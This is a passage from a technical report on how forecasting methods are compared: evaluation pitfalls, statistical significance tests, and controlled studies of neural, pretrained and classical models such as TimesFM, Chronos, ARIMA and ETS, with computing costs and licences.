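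The marketplace study has a mild version of this problem. Two global networks, DeepAR and N-HiTS, had the lowest average scaled errors for individual customers, at 0.806 and 0.809, compared with 0.831 for TimesFM 2.5. But both networks needed more history than some customers had, so their averages cover 10,341 cases, while the TimesFM average covers 11,516. By average rank, DeepAR and TimesFM were practically equal.

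*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) gave statistical models one day per dataset and cut long series to the latest 1,000 values so that the models would finish. This prevents missing results but puts the statistical models at a disadvantage, because the pretrained models could read up to 8,000 values. Qiu and colleagues instead print "nan" where a method produced no usable forecast, so readers can see the failure but cannot include it in an average.

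### Incomplete test batches

Programs that discard the last incomplete batch of test windows accidentally leave out forecasts. A test period of 2,880 hours with a horizon of 720 hours gives 2,161 windows. With a batch size of 32, the program fills 67 batches and drops the last 17 windows. With a batch size of 512, it fills four batches and drops the last 113 windows, or 5.2% of the test.

Qiu and colleagues measured the effect on a dataset from electrical transformers, with a horizon of 336. The number of dropped windows in the table is 17, 49 and 113 for the first three batch sizes above 1, and the same arithmetic gives the other two:

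| Batch size | Windows dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.487 | 0.412 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.414 | 0.483 | 0.408 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.400 | 0.473 | 0.402 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.375 | 0.454 | 0.392 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.356 | 0.436 | 0.383 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.348 | 0.425 | 0.374 |

FEDformer beats PatchTST when all windows are included, but PatchTST is ahead at batch sizes of 64 and above. The dropped windows always come from the end of the test period, which was evidently hard to forecast here, particularly for PatchTST. Dropping them reduces PatchTST's error by 17% without any change to the model. A researcher who tests a new model with large batches and its competitors with small ones could publish an improvement that does not exist.

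To fix this, the program should keep the last batch and weight its score by the number of windows it contains. Averaging the batch scores equally would give each of the last batch's 17 windows nearly twice the weight of a window in a full batch. In the electricity example, splitting 43,800 forecasts into batches of 256 leaves only 24 in the last batch, so mishandling it would hardly affect the overall score.

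### Choosing datasets and set-ups

Researchers also choose which datasets to test on. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque and colleagues (2024) ran 13 methods on 13 datasets and checked how each method would rank on different selections of datasets. Papers typically use about four datasets, and 13 datasets allow 715 different sets of four. With the right four, six of the methods (46%) could come first, and another four could reach the top three. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. ETS had a steadier rank than NHITS.

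A developer who improves a model until it does well on four familiar datasets has fitted the design to them, even without cheating. The analyst can check for this by removing one dataset at a time and recalculating the ranking.

In the 2025 version of their study, Brigato and colleagues found that leaving out a single dataset or horizon was enough to change which model ranked first. Tuning also mattered, reducing DLinear's mean squared error on weather data by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168. When they followed the search procedure from the TimeMixer paper, TimeMixer, iTransformer and PatchTST performed about equally, although TimeMixer had always ranked first in that paper. These results show that rankings among new designs are fragile. They don't show how networks compare with ETS or ARIMA, because the study covered only neural and linear models.

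Pretrained forecasters are just as sensitive to history length. Sikder and Pillutla ran four on 70 of GIFT-Eval's tasks, first with the history length in the benchmark's instructions and then with only 512 values. The shorter history raised the errors of TimesFM-2.5 and Toto by 15%, more than the 12% gap between the best and worst of the top ten entries. GIFT-Eval does not record how much history each model received.

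### Random seeds

A neural network's result also depends on the random seed, the number that determines its starting weights and the order of its training examples. ETS and ARIMA give the same forecast on every run with the same data, so comparing that forecast with the best of several network runs unfairly favors the network.

Suppose five runs of the transformer have test MASEs of 0.740, 0.757, 0.766, 0.773 and 0.789, and ARIMA has 0.760. The best run's MASE is 0.020 lower than ARIMA's, but the average over the five runs is 0.765, which is 0.005 higher. A company that trains one transformer can't know in advance whether it will get the best run, so the average is a better guide to what to expect.

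The company could train five transformers and use the one with the lowest validation error, or average their five forecasts. Both methods are legitimate, and the analyst should score the resulting forecast and include the computation for all five runs. The averaged forecast's absolute or squared error is never higher than the average of the five models' errors, and it is usually lower.

Averaging over seeds can also hide a failed run. In the study by Brigato and colleagues, TimeMixer's mean squared error on exchange rates was 33,705 averaged over three seeds but 1.40 for the best seed, so at least one run must have failed completely. Neither number describes normal use, because a user would probably notice such a failure on the validation period and train again. The analyst should report every run.

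Some pretrained forecasters can give a different forecast each time they run, because they randomly draw many possible futures and report the median. Sikder and Pillutla reproduced Toto's published scores almost exactly with 256 draws per forecast, but missed them by 5.5% with only one draw.

Repeated runs measure only the uncertainty that comes from training. *FreqLens* reports that its improvements in squared error over DLinear and iTransformer are significant at p < 0.001, based on a test across five seeds. The runs varied so little that the improvements were at least 70 times their standard deviation, which rules out a lucky seed. But all five runs forecast the same test period, so the test doesn't show whether the improvements would hold in another year or on another dataset.

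### How much evidence 43,800 forecasts contain

Suppose the transformer's MASE, averaged over its runs, is 0.74 and ARIMA's is 0.76. To judge whether the transformer's lead of 0.02 could be chance, the analyst needs to know how many independent observations it is based on. The test has 43,800 forecasts, one for each district and day, but their errors are not independent. A heatwave raises demand in most districts at once and lasts several days, so if it makes ARIMA's forecasts worse, it affects hundreds of them together.

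For each forecast, the analyst subtracts the transformer's error from ARIMA's. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.30 and those for two districts on the same day have a correlation of 0.1. The 300 districts then provide as much information per day as

$$\frac{300}{1+299\times 0.1}=9.7$$

independent ones. The daily averages are correlated as well. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), a study of AI weather models, adjusts for this with the formula

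$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r_1}{1+r_1}$$

where $n$ is the number of days and $r_1$ the correlation between the differences on successive days. With a correlation of 0.4, 146 days are worth about 63. The whole test therefore contains the information of roughly 600 independent forecasts. The effect on the result is large:

| Treated as independent | Number | Standard error of the lead | Lead divided by standard error |
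|---|---|---|---|
| Every forecast | 43,800 | 0.0014 | 14.0 |
| Every daily average | 146 | 0.0080 | 2.5 |
| Daily averages, adjusted | 63 | 0.0122 | 1.6 |

A ratio of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. The ratio in the first row would make the transformer's lead look certain, but using the last row, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 11% of the time. The formula assumes that the correlation fades steadily from day to day. If the differences follow a weekly pattern, for example because ARIMA is always worse on Mondays, the analyst should compare weekly averages instead.

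### Which test to use

The right test depends on what the analyst wants to generalise to:

| Question | Method | What counts as an observation |
|---|---|---|
| Is one forecast of a series or total better than another? | Diebold-Mariano test | forecast dates, allowing for correlation |
| How large might the lead be on other days or in other districts? | bootstrap interval | blocks of dates, series, or both |
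| Do several methods differ across many datasets? | rank tests with a correction | datasets |

#### The Diebold-Mariano test

This test compares two sets of forecasts for the same dates. Let $d_t$ be the difference between their losses at date $t$, such as the difference in absolute error, and $\bar d$ its average over $n$ dates. The test statistic is

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n}\left(\hat\gamma_0+2\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)}}$$

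where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\hat\gamma_k$ their covariance at a distance of $k$ dates and $h$ the number of steps ahead. The sum is there because forecasts several steps ahead share some of the same surprises. The power company's daily forecasts do not overlap, so the standard formula would leave the sum out. But neighbouring days are still correlated, so the analyst should include several lags anyway.

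With few dates, the test finds differences too often. The usual correction, by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares it with a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For 22 forecasts six steps ahead, this shrinks the statistic by a quarter. For 146 forecasts one step ahead, it changes almost nothing.

On a single series, a model's lower error is often not significant under this test. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper presenting a forecasting program, compares the model chosen by cross-validation with a simple benchmark on 59 M4 series. One step ahead, the chosen model had the lower error on 69% of the series, but the difference was significant on 44%. Twelve steps ahead, the figures were 36% and 8%.

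Pooling many series has the opposite effect. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, no method beat the baseline in a test on 126 errors for the market total. With 66,068 errors for single customers, nearly every difference was significant. The correction above allows for correlation over time but not between customers, so the researchers averaged the differences within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly values. All 19 methods that had beaten the baseline still did, but a smaller lead might not have remained significant.

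A non-significant result does not show that two models are equally good. In the electricity example, the 95% confidence interval for the transformer's lead over ARIMA runs from −0.004 to 0.044. This interval is wide, but it is enough to decide against deploying the transformer. Even a lead of 0.044 would reduce ARIMA's error by only 5.8%, and the transformer needs a 7.5% reduction to cover its extra cost.

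#### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by drawing new test sets from the existing one. The analyst divides the test period into weeks, draws the same number of weeks at random with replacement, and recalculates the difference between the models. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Drawing whole weeks keeps neighbouring days together. Each week must include all the districts and both models, so that drawing a week with a heatwave affects all of them.

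This interval describes how the lead might vary over time in the same 300 districts. To generalize to districts the company might take over later, the analyst also draws districts at random. The test period has only about 21 weeks, so the interval will tend to be somewhat too narrow. Those weeks also cover less than half the year, and no resampling can show how the models would do in spring.

The marketplace study resampled customers 2,000 times. The company's baseline ranked 23rd in 1,992 of those samples, so a few large customers cannot explain its poor rank. Shchur and colleagues publish bootstrap intervals for every pair of models on fev-bench, covering both the share of tasks won and the average improvement.

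The choice between drawing single tasks and drawing whole datasets matters more than the number of draws. GIFT-Eval has 97 forecasting tasks, but they come from only 28 datasets, some of which appear eight times with different frequencies and horizons. Sikder and Pillutla simulated benchmarks of this shape with no true difference between the models. When tasks from the same dataset were correlated, drawing single tasks gave a false alarm in 10–35% of cases instead of the intended 5%. Requiring the difference to appear under both ways of drawing gave false alarms in 6–10% of cases, still above the intended 5%.

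#### Rank tests and many comparisons

To compare several methods across datasets, researchers often use the Friedman test. They rank the $K$ methods on each of $N$ datasets and calculate

$$\chi^2=\frac{12N}{K(K+1)}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bar R_j^2-\frac{K(K+1)^2}{4}\right)$$

where $\bar R_j$ is the average rank of method $j$. If all methods are equally good, the average ranks are close together and the statistic is small. For the six models in the table from Brigato and colleagues, it is 1.14, with a p-value of 0.95. iPatch has the best average rank, but differences this small are entirely normal among equal models.

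If the Friedman test finds a difference, the next step is to compare pairs of methods. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test orders the differences between two methods by size and checks whether the large ones mostly favour one of them. With many pairs, some will appear to differ by chance, so the p-values need a correction. Holm's method compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. With only seven datasets, the smallest possible p-value of a two-sided signed-rank test is 0.016, so no pair can pass this correction if there are more than three comparisons.

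Brigato and colleagues did not require a significant Friedman test before comparing pairs of models. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets, which they report as a significant improvement with a p-value of 0.05. If the two models were equally good, the exact two-sided probability of a split at least that uneven would be 0.057. Six models make 15 pairs, so Holm's method would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.0033. The evidence that iPatch is better than iTransformer is therefore weak.

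Researchers disagree about whether to rank methods on each series or each dataset. *SETAR-Tree* (2022), which introduces a tree-based forecaster, ranks them on each series, partly because its methods forecast each series separately. This gives the test far more observations, but the errors can still be correlated if the series cover the same events. A very large dataset can also determine the result, which is why *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) left the monthly M4 data out of its tests. In the marketplace study, up to eight forecasts of the same customer counted as separate observations. Using only one forecast per customer raised the difference in average rank needed for significance from 0.37 to 0.92.

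By these standards, most leaderboards lack the evidence to support their rankings. Sikder and Pillutla estimate that two neighbouring entries on GIFT-Eval would have to differ by about 6.8 in average rank for a test to detect the difference reliably. The typical gap in the top ten is 0.91, and no neighbouring pair differs significantly after Holm's correction. Detecting the typical gap would take about 48 times as many datasets. On BOOM, a benchmark with 2,554 series from software monitoring, all nine neighbouring pairs differ significantly if every series counts as independent, but only five do if the series are grouped into 23 domains.

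They suggest reporting a group of leading entries that are indistinguishable given the data. On GIFT-Eval, this group has three members by average rank and 16 by geometric mean. The top ten all choose among or combine several forecasters for each series, and nine lack code to reproduce their results. The group of 16 also includes TimesFM-3, a single pretrained model that anyone can download.

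## What controlled comparisons have found

A leaderboard applies the same rules to every model, and those rules often favor either neural or statistical models. Several studies have compared the two more carefully, but each still puts at least one of them at a disadvantage, so readers have to judge how much that could have changed the result.

### Networks trained on the data at hand

In their 2022 study, Makridakis and colleagues removed the main handicap of their 2018 comparison, in which every network had trained on a single series. They went back to the same 1,045 monthly M3 series and trained four kinds of network on all of them together, using Amazon's GluonTS software. They tuned the settings on the last 18 months before the test period. They then trained 50 copies of each network from different random starts and took the median of the copies' forecasts. The median over all 200 networks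 formed the neural ensemble, and its main opponent was a combination of ARIMA and ETS:

| Method | sMAPE, months 1–6 | sMAPE, months 13–18 | sMAPE, all 18 months | MASE | Computing time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 9.55% | 15.36% | 11.98% | 0.91 | 44 |
| ETS | 9.09% | 13.72% | 11.17% | 0.90 | 34 |
| ARIMA and ETS combined | 8.93% | 13.66% | 10.97% | 0.88 | 78 |
| DeepAR (recurrent), 50 copies | 9.23% | 13.60% | 11.25% | 0.93 | 9,064 |
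| Feed-forward network, 50 copies | 10.09% | 13.69% | 11.51% | 0.91 | 1,370 |
| Transformer, 50 copies | 9.21% | 13.80% | 11.36% | 0.96 | 1,374 |
| WaveNet (convolutional), 50 copies | 10.41% | 13.45% | 11.51% | 0.97 | 8,872 |
| All 200 networks | 8.83% | 12.50% | 10.41% | 0.86 | 20,680 |

No single type of network beat ETS on these series, even as an ensemble of 50 copies. An ensemble of all 200 networks had a 5% lower sMAPE and a 2% lower MASE than the statistical combination, so the networks needed a large and varied ensemble to beat the statistical methods.

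On all 3,003 M3 series, the neural ensemble's sMAPE was 12.27%, which is 5.9% below the 13.04% of the ARIMA and ETS combination. Makridakis and colleagues also list published results for a stronger statistical method, EXP, from 2019, which had an sMAPE of 12.71%. The neural ensemble's error is only 3.5% below that, and DeepAR, the best of the four networks, only matches EXP. The global networks may also have benefited from leakage, because the M3 series cover different dates, but nobody has measured how much this helped them.

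More recent evidence in favour of networks comes from smart meters. Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting*, compared nine neural forecasters with a seasonal naive forecast and a seasonal ARIMA. One of their two datasets covers the hourly electricity use of 560 London households. They trained each network on all the households together and fitted ARIMA separately to each one. These are some of the errors for forecasts of the next 24 hours:

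| Method | Past hours read | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 24 | 0.240 | 0.241 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 72 | 0.196 | 0.246 |
| DLinear | 24 | 0.177 | 0.227 |
| PatchTST | 24 | 0.167 | 0.214 |
| Crossformer | 24 | 0.165 | 0.217 |
| DLinear | 168 | 0.139 | 0.199 |
| PatchTST | 168 | 0.133 | 0.193 |

With only a day of input, all nine networks had lower squared and absolute errors than both baselines. On the second dataset, which has readings every 15 minutes from 73 American households, both baselines did worse than a constant forecast of the average would have.

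Kavoosighafi and colleagues found that Crossformer forecast household consumption with a squared error 0.031 lower than ARIMA's. DLinear, a linear regression that they count as a deep learning model, achieved 0.019 of that reduction, so more than half of the improvement doesn't require a deep network. They conclude that learned representations capture consumption better than statistical approaches, but this part of the improvement could instead come from sharing parameters across households or from forecasting all 24 hours directly.

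The ARIMA in this study was also weak. It modeled only daily seasonality, and its absolute error was higher than the seasonal naive forecast's. The weekly cycle evidently matters, because extending DLinear's input from a day to a week cut its squared error by 21%, while replacing DLinear with PatchTST at either length cut it by 4–6%. The networks were also at a disadvantage, since each trained for five epochs with default settings. The short training probably made little difference, because training for ten epochs in preliminary runs did not improve results on the validation period.

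### Pretrained forecasters

#### Simulated series

*Foundation or Formula?* rules out one major source of leakage by generating its test data. The researchers wrote down their data-generating processes, methods and tests on 8 September 2026, before making any forecasts. Five of the nine processes come from ARIMA and exponential smoothing models. The other four produce series with a sudden jump in level, S-shaped growth, demand with many zeros, or changing volatility. For each process, the researchers generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), for a total of 7,200 series in 36 scenarios. Every method forecast the next 12 values.

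The table counts the scenarios in which each method had the lowest average MASE. It also divides each method's MASE by that of the best method in the same scenario:

| Method | Scenarios won | Ratio to the best, median scenario | Ratio to the best, worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| ARIMA | 10 | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Seasonal naive | 4 | 1.20 | 5.65 |
| ETS | 2 | 1.19 | 3.50 |
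| Theta | 2 | 1.25 | 4.69 |
| Combination of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 2 | 1.11 | 3.00 |

Classical methods won 20 scenarios and TimesFM-3 won 16, but the 20 wins are split among five methods, and a user would have to know in advance which one to pick. The count is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 13 to 20 wins for TimesFM-3. Compared with one classical method at a time, TimesFM-3 was significantly better in 113 of 180 tests and significantly worse in 19. Only ARIMA roughly matched it, with nine wins and 11 losses.

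TimesFM-3's main advantage was that it never failed badly. Its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best method's in at least one case. The researchers added this measure after fixing their protocol, so it deserves less weight than the planned tests. The advantage also didn't extend to pretrained forecasters in general. The worst ratio was 2.18 for the older TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex and 2.75 for Chronos-2, all close to ARIMA's or higher.

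The comparison gave the classical methods the length of the seasonal cycle but did not give it to TimesFM-3. An analyst with monthly data would normally know this length, so providing it is reasonable for the best-use question. The researchers checked its effect in two ways. Giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an extra input made it less accurate in seven of eight seasonal scenarios. When the researchers generated new series with random parameters and made the classical methods test for seasonality themselves, ARIMA was still more accurate than TimesFM-3 on seasonal ARIMA data with at least four cycles.

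That second check also shows how much a method's worst-case ratio depends on the other methods. ARIMA's worst ratio fell from 2.12 to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55, although ARIMA's MASE in that scenario stayed at 2.30. The ratio fell because the best method in that scenario changed. The seasonal naive forecast had been best, with a MASE of 1.09, but without the cycle length its MASE rose to 4.26, and TimesFM-3 became the best method with 1.45.

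#### Data from 2025 and 2026

*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* uses real data and a forecast origin of 1 January 2026. It compares 13 methods on seven groups of series, with a different number of steps ahead for each frequency. The MASE scores for six of the methods were:

| Group (number of series) | Seasonal naive | Theta | ARIMA | N-BEATS, trained on the group | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
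| Wikipedia page views, daily (500) | 1.080 | 0.961 | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.734 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly (500) | 1.642 | 1.499 | 1.505 | 1.326 | 1.106 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly (500) | 0.822 | 0.746 | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.620 | 0.623 |
| Weather, hourly (300) | 1.359 | 1.280 | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 | 1.069 |
| Air quality, hourly (379) | 1.142 | 1.120 | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 | 0.901 |
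| Danish electricity, hourly (46) | 1.443 | 1.045 | 1.183 | 1.227 | 1.155 | 1.157 |
| Exchange rates, daily (29) | 2.405 | 2.448 | 2.502 | 2.539 | 2.390 | 2.418 |

Pretrained models clearly performed best in the first five groups. Theta came first on electricity, but several pretrained models were not significantly different from it. On exchange rates, the test showed no significant difference between any of the 13 methods.

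N-BEATS, which had no pretraining, also beat every classical method in four of the groups. On air quality it achieved 94% of Chronos-2's improvement over ARIMA, so most of that improvement did not require pretraining.

The researchers state that every pretrained model came out before 2026, but Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, according to *Foundation or Formula?*. The error probably matters little, because TimesFM-3's documented real-world training data end in November 2023, and the older TimesFM-2.5 scored almost as well on the Wikipedia data.

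An advantage from pretraining on the same source is harder to rule out. Wikipedia page views make up most of TimesFM's pretraining data. Among the six pretrained models, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better on average than the Chronos models on Wikipedia data, but only 0.09 places better on other data. Both groups forecast the same series, so the difficulty of the series can't explain this difference. Still, pretraining on the same source accounts for only a small part of the advantage over classical methods. On daily page views, Chronos-2's MASE was 0.194 below ARIMA's, and TimesFM-3's was a further 0.045 lower. This reasoning assumes that the Chronos models were pretrained on much less of such data, which the study did not establish.

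The researchers gave the classical methods no seasonal period for weekly data, because a search over a 52-week season ran out of memory. These methods therefore could not model a yearly pattern in the group where the pretrained models had their largest lead, 28%. For hourly data, the classical methods had a daily season but no weekly one. With one forecast origin and a 48-hour horizon, the hourly groups cover only New Year's Day and 2 January, so Theta's win on the electricity data is weak evidence about ordinary days.

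Classical methods did better in a smaller test in *Foundation or Formula?*, which compared forecasts of 101 monthly macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, made using the previous 240 months of data. ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, followed by TiRex and the statistical combination with 0.556, while TimesFM-3 had 0.607. The difference between TimesFM-3 and ARIMA was not significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average, including short-term interest rates whose recent fall it extended too far.

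The two studies also scored prediction intervals. On the seven groups, intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained an average of 74% for TimesFM-3 and 71% for Moirai 2, compared with 85% for ARIMA and 89% for Theta. On simulated data, TimesFM-3's intervals contained close to 80% of outcomes on average. A company that uses forecasts to decide how much reserve to hold should therefore check the intervals on its own data, even if the point forecasts are better.

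#### Different amounts of training data

Jerome and Simon asked how much data a classical method needs to match a pretrained forecaster. They trained four methods (seasonal naive, ETS, ARIMA and boosted trees) on between 2% and 100% of the training data from each of 30 public datasets. For each dataset, they compared the best of these with the best of six pretrained models used without further training.

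Pretrained models won at every amount of training data on 16 of the 30 datasets. On the other 14, a classical method caught up. It needed at most 5% of the training data on six of these and at least 20% on the other eight. With all the training data, pretrained models were ahead on 18 datasets and classical methods on 12.

The first of these results is weaker because ETS and ARIMA were trained on at most 200 values. On eight of the 16 datasets, even 2% of the data exceeds that limit, so ETS and ARIMA had the same fit at all six amounts of data, and only the boosted trees could improve with more history. Those eight datasets therefore do not show whether ARIMA would catch up if it were trained on more data.

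The 24-step cap on season length also matters. It gave ARIMA and ETS a season of 24 weeks for weekly influenza data with a yearly cycle, and six hours for two datasets with readings every 15 minutes. The pretrained side did better on all three. On the influenza data, its MASE was 1.77 against 2.76 for ETS, and the wrong season could explain part of that gap.

A third limit is that the models kept the coefficients learned from the first 60% of each series, while the test used the last 20%. In the dataset of hourly electricity use, the coefficients were therefore at least 219 days old. ETS and ARIMA did receive up to 2,000 recent values when they forecast, so their estimates of the current level were up to date.

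Individual results are unreliable for both sides because the researchers averaged each large collection, such as the M4 hourly data, into a single series and tested each series with at most five forecasts. They also chose the best of six pretrained models and the best of four competitors by test error, which favours the pretrained models because there were more of them. Many of the datasets may also have been in the models' pretraining data. The study is a good reason to run a small trial before buying graphics processors, but its count of 16 to 14 is not a reliable comparison of the two families.

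#### Public leaderboards

*Foundation or Formula?* notes that GIFT-Eval and fev-bench both include seasonal naive, automatic ETS and automatic ARIMA among their baselines. None of these three baselines is among the top ten entries that Sikder and Pillutla examined on GIFT-Eval. GIFT-Eval limits statistical models to 1,000 past values, which may worsen their results, and a company using these models would not have to impose that limit.

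### Conditions that favour each family

#### Length of the series

Pretrained forecasters have their clearest advantage when a series is very short. In *Foundation or Formula?*, the researchers took 1,000 monthly M4 series and hid all but the most recent values from every method. The full series had a median length of 281 months. The MASE scores on the official test period were:

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Last 96 months | Full history |
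|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| Combination of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |

With two years of history, TiRex had a 6% lower error than the statistical combination, but the two performed equally well with four years. Part of TiRex's advantage with two years could come from M4 data in the pretraining corpora, but the simulated series gave a similar result.

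Much of ARIMA's trouble with short series comes from choosing the model. On 24-value series from three of the simulated processes, automatic ARIMA's error was 10–14% higher than that of an ARIMA given the correct numbers of lags and differences. When given those numbers, ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 scenarios generated by ARIMA processes. Forecasters never know the correct numbers for real data, so a pretrained model is a sensible default for short series.

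Jerome and Simon suggest the same for seasonal series with fewer than 700 training values. Their rule needs regular rechecking, because a classical method eventually overtook the pretrained models on five of the ten datasets the rule covers. On the monthly M3 data, ARIMA ended with a MASE of 0.60, compared with 2.06 for a pretrained model. The rule also does not extend to small networks, because classical methods beat them in nearly all of the SynForecast comparisons.

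#### Seasonality

In simulations, a regular season with at least four observed cycles favours ARIMA, and sometimes an even simpler method. The seasonal naive forecast beat TimesFM-3 at every series length on the simulated seasonal ARIMA data. Theta did badly on these data, with a MASE of 4.16 on series of 200 values, because it estimates one fixed seasonal pattern and the pattern in these series drifts.

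Real series do not follow such a simple rule. On the 1,000 M4 series, with up to three forecast origins each, MASE was 0.923 for ARIMA and 0.914 for TimesFM-3, which was not a significant difference. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, pretrained models led by 12.5% on weather, the most seasonal group, but trailed Theta on electricity, the next most seasonal.

Jerome and Simon tried to predict whether and how soon a classical method would catch up, using four features of each dataset, including its length and seasonal strength. Their classifier was right for 40% of the datasets, but always guessing that the classical method would never catch up would have been right for 53%. They noticed that classical methods caught up early on smooth, slowly changing series such as exchange rates, river flow and wind power, where simple extrapolation is hard to beat. This pattern comes from the same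 30 datasets, so it needs testing on new ones.

#### Number of related series

Neural forecasters trained from scratch benefit most from a large collection of similar series. In a 2018 comparison on the M3 data, networks trained on one series at a time did worse than statistical methods, but in 2022 an ensemble trained on all the series together did better. Machine learning models trained across series also beat statistical methods in M4 and M5, though *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) describes the differences as small.

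But sharing parameters doesn't help every model. Makridakis and colleagues also fitted a single linear regression to all M3 series of the same frequency. Its sMAPE on quarterly data was 17.5%, compared with 10.0% for the naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment. It did much better on yearly data, which have no seasonal pattern. The M3 series have very different seasonal patterns, so a single set of eight quarterly weights cannot fit them all. The London households are more alike, which may be why a shared linear model worked well there.

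A company with many related series can also use them to improve statistical forecasts. The M4 runner-up, a 2018 method, did this by learning how to combine such forecasts. On the 1,000 M4 series, it had a MASE of 0.889, compared with 0.916 for TiRex, the best pretrained forecaster tested. The runner-up was trained specifically for M4, while the pretrained models were not tuned for these series, so its lead shows the value of adapting a method to a collection of series.

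#### Horizon

In the 2022 study, the neural ensemble's sMAPE was 8.1% higher than that of the ARIMA and ETS combination one month ahead and 8.4% lower 18 months ahead. The ensemble had the lower error from the fourth month onward.

Makridakis and colleagues suspected that the networks gained from training on the whole 18-month horizon, whereas ARIMA and ETS are fitted to minimise one-step errors. To test this, they fitted Holt's trend method both ways. The version fitted to one-step errors was better at short horizons, and the version fitted to errors over 18 months was better at long ones. Statistical models may therefore be able to match some of the networks' advantage at long horizons. An analyst who cares about forecasts 18 months ahead should fit the statistical model for that horizon before comparing it with a network.

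Pretrained forecasters can do poorly at even longer horizons. When *Foundation or Formula?* extended its simulations to 48 steps, ARIMA had the smaller worst-case ratio over the last 24 steps, 1.41 against 1.80. These figures leave out S-shaped growth, where the pretrained models did far worse. One set of those series had already levelled off near 200, but TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 on average. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for the naive forecast. Comparing a long forecast with the recent level of the series would catch this mistake.

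### Measured costs

Two of the 2026 studies timed their methods. The first column below is for simulated monthly series of 96 values, and the second is the median over the seven groups of real data:

| Method | Seconds per series, *Foundation or Formula?* | Seconds per series, *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 0.009 | 0.043 |
| ETS | 0.107 | 0.136 |
| ARIMA | 2.370 | 3.848 |
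| TimesFM-3 | 0.025 on a GPU, 0.047 on a processor | 0.027 |
| Chronos-2 | not timed | 0.018 |

The median factor of 54 between automatic ARIMA and a pretrained model depends heavily on which pretrained model is used. In the second study, the ratio of medians is 53 for TimesFM-2.5, 143 for TimesFM-3 and 308 for the smallest Chronos model.

Elapsed time also overstates how much computation ARIMA needs. In the first study, ARIMA took 50 times as long as TimesFM-3 on a CPU, but ARIMA ran on one core while TimesFM-3 used 12 threads. If all 12 were busy, ARIMA needed about four times as much CPU time as TimesFM-3, and ETS needed less than a fifth as much as TimesFM-3. At the invented rental prices used earlier, an hour on a GPU costs as much as 50 hours on a core. Compared with TimesFM-3 on the GPU, ARIMA would then cost about twice as much and Theta less than a hundredth as much.

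Networks trained from scratch need far more computing time. The 200 networks in the 2022 study took 14 days, 265 times as long as the ARIMA and ETS combination. Tuning took another 7,289 hours, or about ten months. Makridakis and colleagues found that about 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate in a third of the computing time. The smart-meter networks needed less time. With a day of input, DLinear trained in 22 minutes, PatchTST in 51 and Crossformer in 332.

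The licence may matter more to a company than any of these times. Google licenses the TimesFM-3 weights only for non-commercial use, so a company would need a separate agreement to forecast with the model. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 are free for commercial use, but neither was as dependable as TimesFM-3 in the simulations.
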